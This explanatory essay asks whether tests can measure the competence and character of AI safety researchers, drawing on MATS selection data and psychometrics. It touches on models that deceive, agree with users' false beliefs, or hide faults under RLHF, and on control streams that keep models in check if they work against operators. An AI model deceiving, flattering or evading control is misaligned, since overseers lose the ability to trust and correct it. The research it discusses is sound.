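# Can the competence and character of AI safety researchers be measured?

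## What a validated measure is and who would use one

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It ranges from experiments on the inner workings of language models to proposals for regulation. People usually enter the field by being selected for a fellowship, a laboratory job or a grant. One large fellowship, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), places researchers with experienced mentors for ten to twelve weeks. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers.

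Anyone choosing among applicants wants to know which of them can do the work, which care whether AI is safe, and which deserve trust. A test that measured these qualities would be valuable, but how valuable depends on the decision. The same test can work well for narrowing down two thousand applications but poorly for choosing between the last two.

### How MATS chooses

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The MATS (2026) selection analysis, a website of 31 short studies dated 10 May 2026, gives the most detailed account of how MATS selects participants and describes three stages.

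In Stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and picked the research tracks that interested them, such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy & Strategy. A large language model then screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar.

In Stage 2, a language model scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. For the Empirical track, by far the most popular, the composite score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Technical execution was itself a weighted sum of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%), so mathematics counted for 7% of the composite score. A multiplier reduced the research score of applicants whose experience was less related to the work they were applying for, down to 60% of its value for the least related backgrounds.

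In Stage 3 applicants chose particular "streams", each of which is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors could interview people or set them work tests, and then ranked the ones they wanted. The counts below are from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Point in the process | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
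| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% |
| Interview, work test or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

About 1,400 people were therefore out of consideration before mentors read applications. Mentors then narrowed the remaining 804 to 189.

Mentors also score the fellows they take on for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. A fellow's overall rating is the average of these four scores, on a scale that runs to about 10. The analysis uses the ratings from four earlier cohorts as its measure of success. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when the analysis appeared.

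Several weaknesses limit how far anyone can rely on the analysis. It has no named author and no peer review, and the samples behind its most interesting results are small, mostly between 55 and 106 fellows per cohort. It also appears to be partly the work of an AI coding assistant, since the notes include remarks such as "Saved to project memory" and the text does not always match the tables. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentor ratings, directly under a table with values of 8%, 34% and 26%. The same page bases its figure for cohort 7.0 on 57 fellows, while the summary in MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37.

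MATS's official public pages support the analysis's outline. The page for the summer 2026 program lists 120 fellows, 100 mentors and a multi-stage admissions process with interviews, work tests and coding assessments. MATS tells applicants that about 4–7% are selected, which is consistent with 126 offers from 2,203 applications. Searches found no MATS publication that confirms the statistics or mentions the analysis. The analysis was probably written with access to real internal data, because it includes details as specific as a bug in one application form. Its numbers are best treated as an organisation's working notes, which are good enough to show the approximate size of an effect but not reliable to the second decimal place.

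MATS has also kept changing its selection process, and each change makes the evidence about the old tests a little less relevant to the new ones. For the winter 2027 cohort, it added a 20-minute reasoning test covering numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning, and a final matching step that uses both applicants' rankings of streams and mentors' rankings of applicants.

### Who else would use a measure

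Laboratories and funders face the same problem, with fewer candidates and more at stake in each. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. The resulting report is a synthesis of impressions, not a count of answers. Its main finding is that senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, so organisations feel they can't risk a bad hire and rely most on having worked with the person, or on the word of a colleague who has. They give less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. They give very little to ordinary academic references because, in the words of one remark in the report, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

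Several interviewees asked for something close to a measure. They wanted mentors to give each fellow a structured evaluation at the end of the program, covering research taste (judgement about which questions and approaches are worth pursuing), speed of execution, communication and independence. Some thought a three-month project too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, so they could screen four or five times as many people.

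These are requests for a better form of personal judgement. A standard form would make mentors' opinions easier to compare, but it would not by itself show that the opinions are right. That requires checking them against what happens later, and the vocabulary of psychological testing distinguishes the parts of that check.

### The terms

A *construct* is the quality that a test is meant to measure. When MATS gives applicants a research-taste assessment, research taste is the construct and the answers are only evidence of it. The evidence is often a *proxy*, something easy to observe that stands in for the quality that matters. For example, MATS wants people who work on AI safety for the right reasons. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, one of its proxies for this is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matches a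 reference ordering, though an applicant can agree with the ordering without caring about any of the risks.

The *criterion* is the later outcome that a test is supposed to predict. The MATS analysis uses mentor ratings as its criterion. These arrive within months and cover every fellow, though MATS's ultimate goal is safer AI.

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same person agree. If two mentors watch the same work and one gives a fellow 9 for research execution while the other gives 5, the rating is unreliable, even if both filled in the form carefully. Real cases are usually harder to interpret. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes applying to nine streams for autumn 2026, with eight rejections and one acceptance. The mentors may have judged the same applicant inconsistently, or they may have had different needs and few places.

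Reliability also limits how well a test can predict a criterion, because the correlation between the two cannot, on average, exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If mentor ratings had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfectly reliable test that captured the fellows' true quality exactly would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the ratings.

*Predictive validity* is the correlation between test scores and a later outcome, called the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the score doesn't help predict how a person will rank on the outcome. If applicants with higher scores on a coding test later received higher mentor ratings, the test would have predictive validity for mentor ratings.

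For a yes-or-no outcome such as selection, *AUC* (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen selected person scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In three MATS cohorts, a commercial coding test had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78 for admission, so the admitted applicant had the higher score in roughly three out of four such pairs.

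A test may have a high AUC for admission only because the selectors looked at the score, so a high AUC doesn't prove that the test works. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports a correlation close to zero between the same coding test and mentor ratings, in samples of 57 to 71 fellows. With 70 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one from about −0.24 to 0.24, so the test could still have a modest benefit. The samples also include only people who were admitted. Studying only people who passed a selection changes the correlation, an effect called *range restriction*, and usually makes a useful test look weaker than it is among all applicants.

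*Discriminant validity* is the extent to which scores for different qualities vary independently. MATS's mentor rating illustrates the difficulty of achieving it. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the four scores that accounts for the most variation in them. That combination would account for about a quarter of the variation if the scores were unrelated and all of it if they were identical. In four cohorts it accounted for between 60% and 69%, with all four scores contributing about equally.

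The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow colours every separate score. That is plausible, but good researchers may also tend to know and care more about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, a different person would have to rate each quality. A second combination accounted for a further 21% to 23% in every cohort, so the scores may not be completely interchangeable. Still, a fellow's 9 for mission alignment can't be read as evidence about mission alignment alone.

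A *validated measure* is a test with published evidence that its scores are repeatable, that they reflect what the test is meant to measure, and that they predict the outcome of interest in people who were not used to build it. The last condition matters because, with enough questions and few enough people, a test builder can find a combination of answers that matches those people's outcomes by chance.

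### What a correlation of 0.3 buys

Suppose a validated test of AI safety competence correlated 0.3 with later performance. Its scores would then account for 9% of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation). That sounds like very little, but a percentage of variation is hard to turn into a decision, and a comparison of two people is easier to picture.

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants is also the better performer is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between score and performance. For *r* = 0.3 the chance is about 60%, so a laboratory that always hired the higher scorer of two would pick the weaker researcher about four times in ten. A coin toss would give 50%, and a test with a correlation of 0.5 would give 67%.

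The test helps a mentor or hiring manager less in choosing between two finalists than between two random candidates, because finalists' scores tend to be close. If the scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread), the higher scorer has about a 51% chance of being better, so the test is barely more useful than a coin flip.

If a fellowship used the same test to admit the 126 highest scorers from 2,203 applicants, those people would average about two standard deviations above the pool on the test, and therefore about 0.6 standard deviations above it in performance. The typical admitted person would perform at around the 73rd percentile of all applicants, compared with the 50th if the fellowship had drawn lots. That is a real gain, even though the test is barely better than a coin flip at picking the stronger performer of any two people. Such a measure would be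 much more useful to MATS, which receives thousands of applications, than to a funder weighing two proposals.

### Competence, willingness and character

There are at least three things to predict, not one as all of this assumes, and people can have any of them without the others.

*Competence* is the ability to do work that makes AI systems safer, including choosing what to work on. *Willingness* is how far a person wants AI to be safe and will give up other goals for it. A person can have competence without willingness. For example, an engineer might test AI models for dangerous behaviour because the job pays well and leads to publications. Her experiments are careful, and her employer fixes real faults because of them. Then another company offers her more money to make its models more powerful with little regard for risk, and she takes the job.

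A lawyer leaves his practice to work on AI safety, lives on his savings and would refuse any job he thought dangerous. He builds a test for deceptive behaviour in models but doesn't notice that it measures something else. His colleagues rely on the test and approve a model they should have held back. The harm comes from his lack of competence, not from a lack of willingness.

The remaining case is harder, because the researcher is both able and committed. She has reported an alarming behaviour in a model, and her report has persuaded a government to act. Later she finds a bug in her code, and when she fixes it the behaviour disappears. She tells no one, because she believes the government was right to act anyway. She lacks *character*, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty and restraint that hold even when they work against a person's interests or no one is watching. More willingness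 would not help her, because her willingness is the motive for the deceit.

If the engineer scored 9 each for domain skill, research execution and AI safety knowledge on MATS's rating form, and 3 for mission alignment, her average would be 7.5, which is at or slightly above the typical rating in past cohorts. The lawyer's low marks for skill would probably lower his average. The researcher who hid her bug could score 9 or 10 on every item, because the form rates mission alignment but not honesty.

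Averaging scores lets strength in one quality offset weakness in another. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of tests of competent AI use at work, instead proposes "non-compensatory" decision rules, which require a candidate to meet a minimum score on each quality. It presents these rules as designs that still need validation. They seem suited to the problem, but they depend on discriminant validity, meaning that the scores must measure distinct qualities. Four separate minimums accomplish little if the mentor sets all four scores from one overall impression.

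### The nearest existing instruments

A search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no validated measure of competence in AI safety research. This is weak evidence that none exists, because it was a single search of one kind of literature and could not have found a hiring test that a laboratory keeps private. Two other facts also suggest that none exists. MATS writes its own tests and revises them from one cohort to the next, and the organisations it interviewed most wanted better evaluations from mentors, which would be an odd priority if a proven test were available.

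There are neighbours, though, and tests of AI literacy are the best developed of them. They ask whether ordinary people understand AI and can use it sensibly. As Verí recounts, a systematic review completed in mid-2024 found 16 such scales, and in 13 of them people simply rated themselves. Tests with right and wrong answers have multiplied since:

- GLAT has 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI. Its developers validated it with 355 students in higher education. Its internal consistency (a form of reliability, the degree to which the questions hang together) was 0.80, and its scores predicted how well people did on tasks with an AI assistant better than their own view of their proficiency did.
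- AICOS has 51 questions on applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, on generative AI and on ethics. In 514 German-speaking adults its internal consistency was 0.83. It correlated 0.58 with another objective test of AI knowledge and 0.04 with self-rated AI literacy.
- AICOS-S, a 12-question version, comes with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. The median score is 8, and a score of 11 marks roughly the top 15%.

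These tests are respectable by the standards of the field, and GLAT has a criterion, performance on a real task, which most tests in this area lack. But they leave out nearly everything an AI safety fellowship would want to know. They contain no research problem and do not test whether someone can judge which problem is worth working on. They are also too easy. If about one adult in seven reaches 11 out of 12, applicants to MATS would bunch at the top and the test could not separate them. Even for ordinary workplaces, Verí finds that none of the reviewed instruments covers all the decisions needed to supervise an AI agent, such as how much access to grant it, when to stop it, and what evidence to demand that it finished the job.

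One of Verí's results does carry over, with some caution. Verí pooled three studies in which people both rated their own AI literacy and took an objective test, and found a correlation of 0.055 between the two, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. The studies have 2,765 participants in total, but all three come from one research program and use the same family of self-ratings, and in the largest the published correlation is inconsistent with the reported significance level. The result is a good reason to distrust any instrument that asks people how much they know, though it doesn't establish a general rule about self-knowledge.

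That includes the closest thing to a test of safety knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In Field's table 63% of the experts had at most heard of it. (The summary of the paper has only 21% having heard of it at all, which the table contradicts.)

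Field chose the terms systematically, from literature reviews of AI safety, but to study experts' opinions, not to select researchers. The experts who worried least about AI were also the least familiar with the ideas. The survey reports no check of the ratings against actual knowledge or later outcomes. Safety researchers did rate themselves as more familiar than the others, as a sound measure would show, but they made up only about 9% of the sample, roughly ten people, and most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship. Someone who has spent a summer among people who use terms like "instrumental convergence" will tick "Know it well" whether or not they can design an experiment, so four ratings of familiarity cannot measure that ability.

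Research ethics has its own tests, in which scientists read dilemmas from professional life and say what they would do. These tests are meant to measure something closer to character than to competence, so they might catch something about the researcher with the hidden bug that a skills test would miss. The search did not cover them, so the negative finding about competence in AI safety research leaves open what a test of professional conduct could add.

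## Competence in building safe AI and the missing measure of success

Engineering is only one part of competence in AI safety. It makes competence look like the easiest of the three qualities to test, because employers routinely test programmers and can check whether a program runs. Researchers disagree about the other parts of competence and about which work helps, and nobody can directly observe how much safer any of that work has made the world.

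### What competence consists of

Three of the four scores that MATS mentors give belong under competence: domain skill, research execution and AI safety knowledge. (Mission alignment is closer to willingness.) MATS arrived at a different division after 31 interviews in early 2024, mostly with researchers, funders and policy experts. It sorted researchers into three types:

- *Connectors* develop theories about how advanced AI might behave, and use them to decide which experiments are worth running.
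- *Iterators* run experiments quickly and let each result shape the next one.
- *Amplifiers* understand the research well enough to contribute to it, but are most useful as managers and communicators.

The types leave different evidence of their ability. MATS considers iterators fairly easy to recognise from their output. Of two researchers who have spent equally long in academia, the one who has written many more papers of the same quality is probably the better iterator. Connectors are much harder to recognise. A few interviewees would have trusted a measure of general intelligence or a programming test, but the most widely accepted method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks. Connectors also tend to take a long time to produce anything useful, so a fellowship has the least evidence about the people who might change the direction of the field.

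Mentors also want researchers to understand the risks. *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* draws on interviews with seven current and former MATS mentors, who often mentioned "strong and concrete models of AI safety". Researchers with such models can explain how an AI system might cause harm and how a particular project would make that harm less likely. The interviewer checked whether mentors simply wanted smarter people and rarely heard them say so, though a reader replied that most of the skills on the list go along with being smart.

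Another part of this competence is the habit, familiar from computer security, of looking for how a system could fail. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) illustrates it with a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. A friend was surprised that a company would post live ants, but Schneier noticed that it would send them to any address on the card, including someone else's.

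Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this habit has an easier half and a harder half. In the fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), he calls the easier half "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal a file of passwords, so she encrypts the file and hides the key.

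The harder half is to find the assumptions that a system's safety rests on and remove as many as possible. A programmer who can do that has the computer store a scrambled version of each password (a one-way hash) instead of the password itself. The hash is enough to check a password but can't be turned back into one, so the system depends much less on nobody reading the password file.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He would rather have a system stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval than leave it running overnight because it is unlikely to improve much by morning. That way, its safety doesn't depend on a guess about how fast it improves. The lawyer in the earlier example didn't examine his assumptions like this. He never asked what had to be true for a good score on his deception test to mean that the model was honest, and the test measured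 something else.

Teachers have exercises for the easier half. One teacher's exam asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. For the harder half, Yudkowsky suggests writing down every factual assumption behind a safety claim and asking whether one really believes it, but he thinks this probably won't work.

In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he argues that the talent is separate from general intelligence and programming ability, and that people without it have trouble recognising who has it. If he is right, judges could validate a test of security mindset only if they already had the talent, and whoever chose the judges would need it too.

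His evidence is thin. He reasons that if every clever programmer had the talent, the internet would be far more secure. But he also describes companies that are behind schedule and release software with security holes because checking takes time. Those companies would make the internet insecure even if their programmers had the talent. One reader of the original dialogue doubted that there are two kinds of thinking, and saw a continuous scale from ordinary to extraordinary paranoia. On that view, a test is easier to imagine. Candidates could read an argument that some system is safe and be scored on how many hidden assumptions they find.

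### Research groups want different things

These parts would be easier to combine into one score if everyone wanted them in the same proportions. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* grouped the fellowship's streams by research area and estimated how strongly five application scores were associated with a mentor's decision to rank an applicant. Interpretability streams study what happens inside a model. Capability evaluations test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help with a biological attack. Control and oversight streams look for ways to keep a model in check even if it works against its operators.

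| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Research skills (adjusted for relevance) | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Software engineering | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | 1.16 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Soft skills | 0.21 | −0.43 | 0.46 |

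The lower five rows are coefficients from a logistic regression, a method for estimating how several scores together relate to a yes-or-no outcome. A coefficient of zero means a score has no relation to the outcome once the other scores are taken into account. The 1.16 for mathematics means that an applicant one standard deviation higher in mathematics, and equal on the other scores, had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream.

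Mathematics was the strongest predictor of success in interpretability and hardly mattered elsewhere, yet it made up only 7% of the central score that decided which applicants interpretability mentors saw. (MATS's commentary describes the weight of mathematics in control streams as strongly negative, but its table shows a small positive number.) Soft skills were associated with success in control and oversight, but with failure in capability evaluations.

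These estimates are rough because each rests on at most 60 ranked applicants, and only about half of the applicants had all five scores. With samples that small, a coefficient has a standard error of at least about 0.2. The gap in mathematics is too large to be explained by chance and the gap in soft skills probably is too, but most of the other differences could be chance. The coefficients also describe the qualities mentors selected for, which may not be the ones that made fellows succeed.

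The same five scores accounted for the interpretability mentors' choices fairly well (an AUC of 0.84) but the capability evaluators' much less well (0.67). MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* offers two explanations for streams that depart from the central score. Their mentors may see something in applicants that the score misses, or they may be ranking on noise. Telling which is right requires comparing the mentors' choices with a later outcome.

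Policy work needs a different kind of assessment. About 445 people applied to MATS's Policy & Strategy track and about 250 to Technical Governance. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, MATS scores these applications on analytical communication instead of technical execution.

Employers also differ in whom they want to hire. In the 2024 interviews, safety teams at the large AI companies mainly wanted experienced iterators to clear a backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised amplifiers. Most small organisations existed to pursue the ideas of the connector who had founded them, so they had little use for another. Several hiring managers said that research vision seemed to go with an unwillingness to compromise, so the best candidate for one role could be a poor one for another.

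Some people also do well at one kind of safety research after doing badly at others. In a comment on the 2023 essay *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy*, one researcher recalls being mediocre in three safety internships in different areas before finding that interpretability was a good fit. A test validated on interpretability researchers may therefore be a poor predictor of how well people would do control or policy work. Tests need to be validated separately for each kind of work, using only a fraction of an already small field each time.

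### Disagreement about which research helps

AI safety researchers also have a deeper disagreement about whether some of these jobs are worth doing. Another commenter on the same essay observes that many researchers consider most of some colleagues' work roughly useless, or even harmful. A third asks discouraged newcomers how many existing research agendas in all of technical alignment would meet the standard they set for their own ideas, and they often answer fewer than five or ten. Those newcomers tend to think the problem is very hard, so they don't represent the field, but their answers show how harshly an informed person can judge existing work.

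Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a disputed success. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Supporters argue that the technique made models far more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and gave researchers a working method to improve on. Critics argue that it turned language models into profitable products, which sped up the race to build more powerful ones. They add that it rewards answers that look good to the people judging them, which could hide a model's faults without removing them.

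Both sides can accept the same facts about what RLHF did to chatbots. They disagree about what would have happened without it, and no experiment can settle that.

Suppose a laboratory wants to validate a competence test on people who work on RLHF, and asks two panels to judge how much each person has contributed to safety. The first panel thinks RLHF helps, so it gives its highest marks to the people who improved it most. The second thinks RLHF does harm and gives those people its lowest marks. If the test measures skill and correlates 0.4 with the first panel's marks, it could correlate −0.4 with the second's. The two sets of marks would then be equally good evidence for opposite decisions about whether to hire the high scorers.

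The problem is harder to notice in a more mixed group. If half of the people worked on RLHF and half on something both panels approved of, the second panel's marks would fall with skill among the RLHF researchers and rise with skill among the others. The two effects could cancel, and a good test of skill would appear to have no validity.

The panels could still validate the same test against narrower criteria they could agree on, such as whether a person's code was correct, whether repeating the experiment gave the same results, and whether the conclusions followed from the data. The commenter who described the disagreement similarly recommends judging junior researchers on core skills that are useful in many research directions, and trying to keep one's opinion of the direction separate.

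A test validated that way would measure how well someone carries out research but not their choice of what to work on. If the second panel is right, that choice decides whether a researcher's skill does good or harm. The commenter accepts that it is fair to judge the person and the direction together for senior researchers, whose job includes choosing the direction.

### The criterion problem

Results usually settle disagreements like this, but in AI safety the results that matter most may never come in a form that anyone could use to score a researcher. Psychologists who study hiring use the term *criterion problem* for the lack of a good outcome to check a test against.

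People want safety research to lower the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can observe a probability. If no disaster has happened by 2040, safety research may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. If a disaster does happen, the research may still have made it less likely. Nobody can see what would have happened if a particular researcher had taken another job.

The next best outcome is work that other people build on. A MATS staff member estimates that the fellowship's most important results, such as new research organisations, leading roles for alumni and research that defines a field, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program ends. By then MATS has admitted at least one more cohort, probably using different tests. Most of these results may also come from very few people. An organiser of another training program guesses that the best three participants in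 a group of fifteen often achieve more than the other twelve combined. If that is right, the result of a study of 100 fellows would depend mostly on about twenty of them, and one surprising career could change its conclusion.

Selectors therefore use substitutes that are available sooner. Two such substitutes at MATS are mentor ratings and reviewers' scores for the research plan each fellow writes during the program. If both measured how good a fellow is, they should agree. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are two versions of the plan) compares the plan scores with mentor ratings and later publications.

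| Cohort | Correlation with mentor rating | With having published | With number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correlations with publications are about as close to zero as we would expect in samples of 76 to 100 people if there were no relation. But research takes a while to publish, and the latest cohort had had little time to do so by May 2026.

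The correlations with mentor ratings are weak, and MATS notes that they fall from one cohort to the next, though the fall could easily be chance. An observed correlation of 0.23 among 72 fellows is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.44, and 0.06 among 86 fellows is compatible with one from −0.15 to 0.27. A true correlation of about 0.13 in every cohort would fit all three results.

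MATS suggests that the plan scores and the mentor ratings may measure different real qualities. For example, the newer plan rubric may reward reducing AI risk, while mentors reward good execution. MATS also considers it possible that the samples are too small to show anything but noise. It concludes that mentor ratings are the cleaner measure. That may be true, but a low correlation between the two measures isn't evidence for it, because the correlation would be just as low if the plan scores were good and the ratings poor.

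### What a mentor's rating measures

A separate problem with the ratings is that their four scores tend to rise and fall together. A single combination of the scores accounts for 60% to 69% of their variation, which would imply a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between any two scores if every pair were equally correlated.

If mentors' ratings of the four qualities go together because of a halo effect, a test that predicted the ratings would only predict whom mentors think well of, for whatever reason. If the qualities themselves go together, the overall rating measures something real, and a short test of it might predict all four.

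MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* advises against building a separate predictor for each score, because they would all converge on the same thing. The data don't fully support this advice. If one impression drove all four scores equally and the rest were noise, the remaining variation would split about evenly into three parts, each 10% to 13% of the total. But the second combination of scores accounts for roughly twice that in every cohort. A pattern that repeats in four cohorts is unlikely to be chance, so mentors probably do distinguish at least two qualities. MATS doesn't report what the second combination consists of.

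MATS may already have the data to tell the two explanations apart. Some fellows received more than one evaluation, and the analysis averages them. If different mentors wrote those evaluations, MATS could compare one mentor's score for skill with another's score for mission alignment. Any correlation that remained would suggest that fellows who have one quality tend to have the other. Comparing the mentors' scores would also show how reliable the ratings are, which MATS has not published.

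### How much an imperfect criterion can hide

Reliability matters because noise in a criterion makes a good test look poor. Suppose a test of research skill has a true correlation of 0.5 with the quality that mentors are trying to rate. The test has a reliability of 0.8, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The correlation one should expect to observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

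0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

The test now seems to account for 10% of the variation in quality when it really accounts for 25%. A study would also need about 76 people, most of a MATS cohort, to detect the weaker correlation of 0.32, compared with about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. These figures assume the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of finding a real effect.

A second mentor could reduce this problem by rating each fellow independently. The average of the two ratings would have a reliability of about 0.67, and the expected correlation would rise to 0.37. More raters would bring the expected correlation closer to its true value.

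More raters can't help if the ratings measure the wrong thing. Suppose a test correlates 0.3 with mentor ratings, and the ratings correlate 0.5 with a fellow's real contribution to safety. (The 0.5 is invented, since no one has measured it.) It is tempting to conclude that the test must predict contribution at least a little. But three correlations only have to be consistent with one another, and that leaves a wide range for the third:

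0.3 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.15 ± 0.83

The correlation between the test and real contribution could be anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.98, so the test could be a nearly perfect predictor or could favour people who contribute less.

The extremes are unlikely. If the test predicts contribution only through whatever the ratings measure, the correlation is 0.15, and the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better contributor about 55% of the time. But the correlation could also be negative without anything unusual happening. Mentors might reward both good research and fluency in the field's current ideas, while the test mostly measures fluency. In that case, if the most fluent people tend to join popular projects that didn't need them, the test will correlate positively with ratings and negatively with contribution.

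If a test correlates at 0.3 with mentors' ratings, it is guaranteed to correlate positively with real contribution only if the ratings themselves correlate above 0.95 with real contribution. That is implausible for a mentor's opinion after twelve weeks.

### Building part of the criterion

Validation may still be possible, because parts of AI safety research have answers that someone can check. Similarly, medical schools can test whether a student reads an X-ray correctly, even though they can't observe how many lives she will save as a doctor.

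Prizes are one attempt to create a measure of success. The Alignment Awards invited proposals on two problems: AI systems that learn the wrong goal from their training, and AI systems that resist being shut down. Three junior researchers scored the entries, and three senior ones chose the winners from the highest-scoring ones. An experimenter who wanted to spot talented safety researchers early then tested whether GPT-4 could pick the winners from 500-word summaries of the entries.

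The choice of prizes shows how scarce good criteria are. The experimenter had rejected citations because safety papers had too few, votes on research forums because the quality of the first few paragraphs predicted them, and first jobs because the data were too hard to collect.

The two methods gave contradictory results. Labelling entries one at a time, GPT-4 with the best instructions found the winner of the wrong-goal contest in 7 of 10 runs and the winner of the shutdown contest in none. When it instead compared entries in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, it found the shutdown winner in 5 of 10 runs and the wrong-goal winner in none. Much of the difference may come from judging the methods by whether they found the winner. One of the judges recalled that the shutdown winner was far better than any other entry, while the wrong-goal contest had no such clear winner.

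A current model might well do better than GPT-4, but two contests with one winner each would provide too little evidence to prove it. While testing instructions, the experimenter also found that GPT-4 predicted major achievements in AI safety for someone who had written a prize-winning science fiction story.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a criterion that, unlike a prize, mostly doesn't depend on judges. They asked both human researchers and AI agents to propose ways of training a small language model out of a particular fault, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score combined the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark, and was zero if any one benchmark didn't improve. They disqualified methods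 that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The 28 human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and used to train the model three times. They submitted 30 ideas for seven faults. On all seven, the best method from the agents (five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 working in parallel) beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this.

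Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could see their results and try again, while the humans had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance.

The experiment has two advantages as a measure of human researchers, though that was not its purpose. A researcher's reputation can't raise the score, and people who disagree about RLHF could agree on whether a model has become less deceptive on a given benchmark. But almost everyone submitted a single idea, so the scores can't distinguish a good researcher from a lucky one. Training the model three times averages out chance in the training, but not in the choice of idea. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the task couldn't rank the people who attempted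 them. And because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, the task didn't measure how well they learn from results, which is what iterators are best at. A better version would give each person several faults to work on and let them revise their ideas after seeing the first results.

Forecasting tournaments are another way to get checkable answers. Participants give probabilities for events that will soon be settled, and their forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded tournaments between 2011 and 2015 in which the best forecasters in one year tended to remain among the best in the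 next, which is the kind of reliability a test needs.

Questions for safety researchers could be about experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents described each training method in a short paper before they knew its score. Applicants could read two of these papers and say which method worked better. That would test the part of research taste concerned with how to approach a given problem. Scores based on hundreds of these questions would be far more reliable than scores based on one idea per person.

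Both kinds of task start from a problem that someone else chose. Tournaments can cover only events that someone thought of and that will be settled soon. Training tasks need a benchmark, so they leave out dangers that nobody can yet measure and questions where even experts can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues propose that people should choose or build the benchmarks while AI agents search for methods that do well on them. They also found that agents starting from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. If that holds up, these tasks measure the skills that human researchers will need least.

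The tasks also depend on the assumption that the benchmark measures deception, which is the sort of assumption Yudkowsky would want a researcher to question. Someone who spent the eight hours discovering that it doesn't would have scored nothing, though theirs might have been the most useful contribution of the 28.

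## Skill tests given to applicants for AI safety research

MATS already collects checkable answers from its applicants. It has given them a coding test, an exercise in research taste and, for one stream, a five-hour engineering task, and it scores their past experience. It can compare the results with which applicants mentors wanted and how highly mentors later rated those who became fellows.

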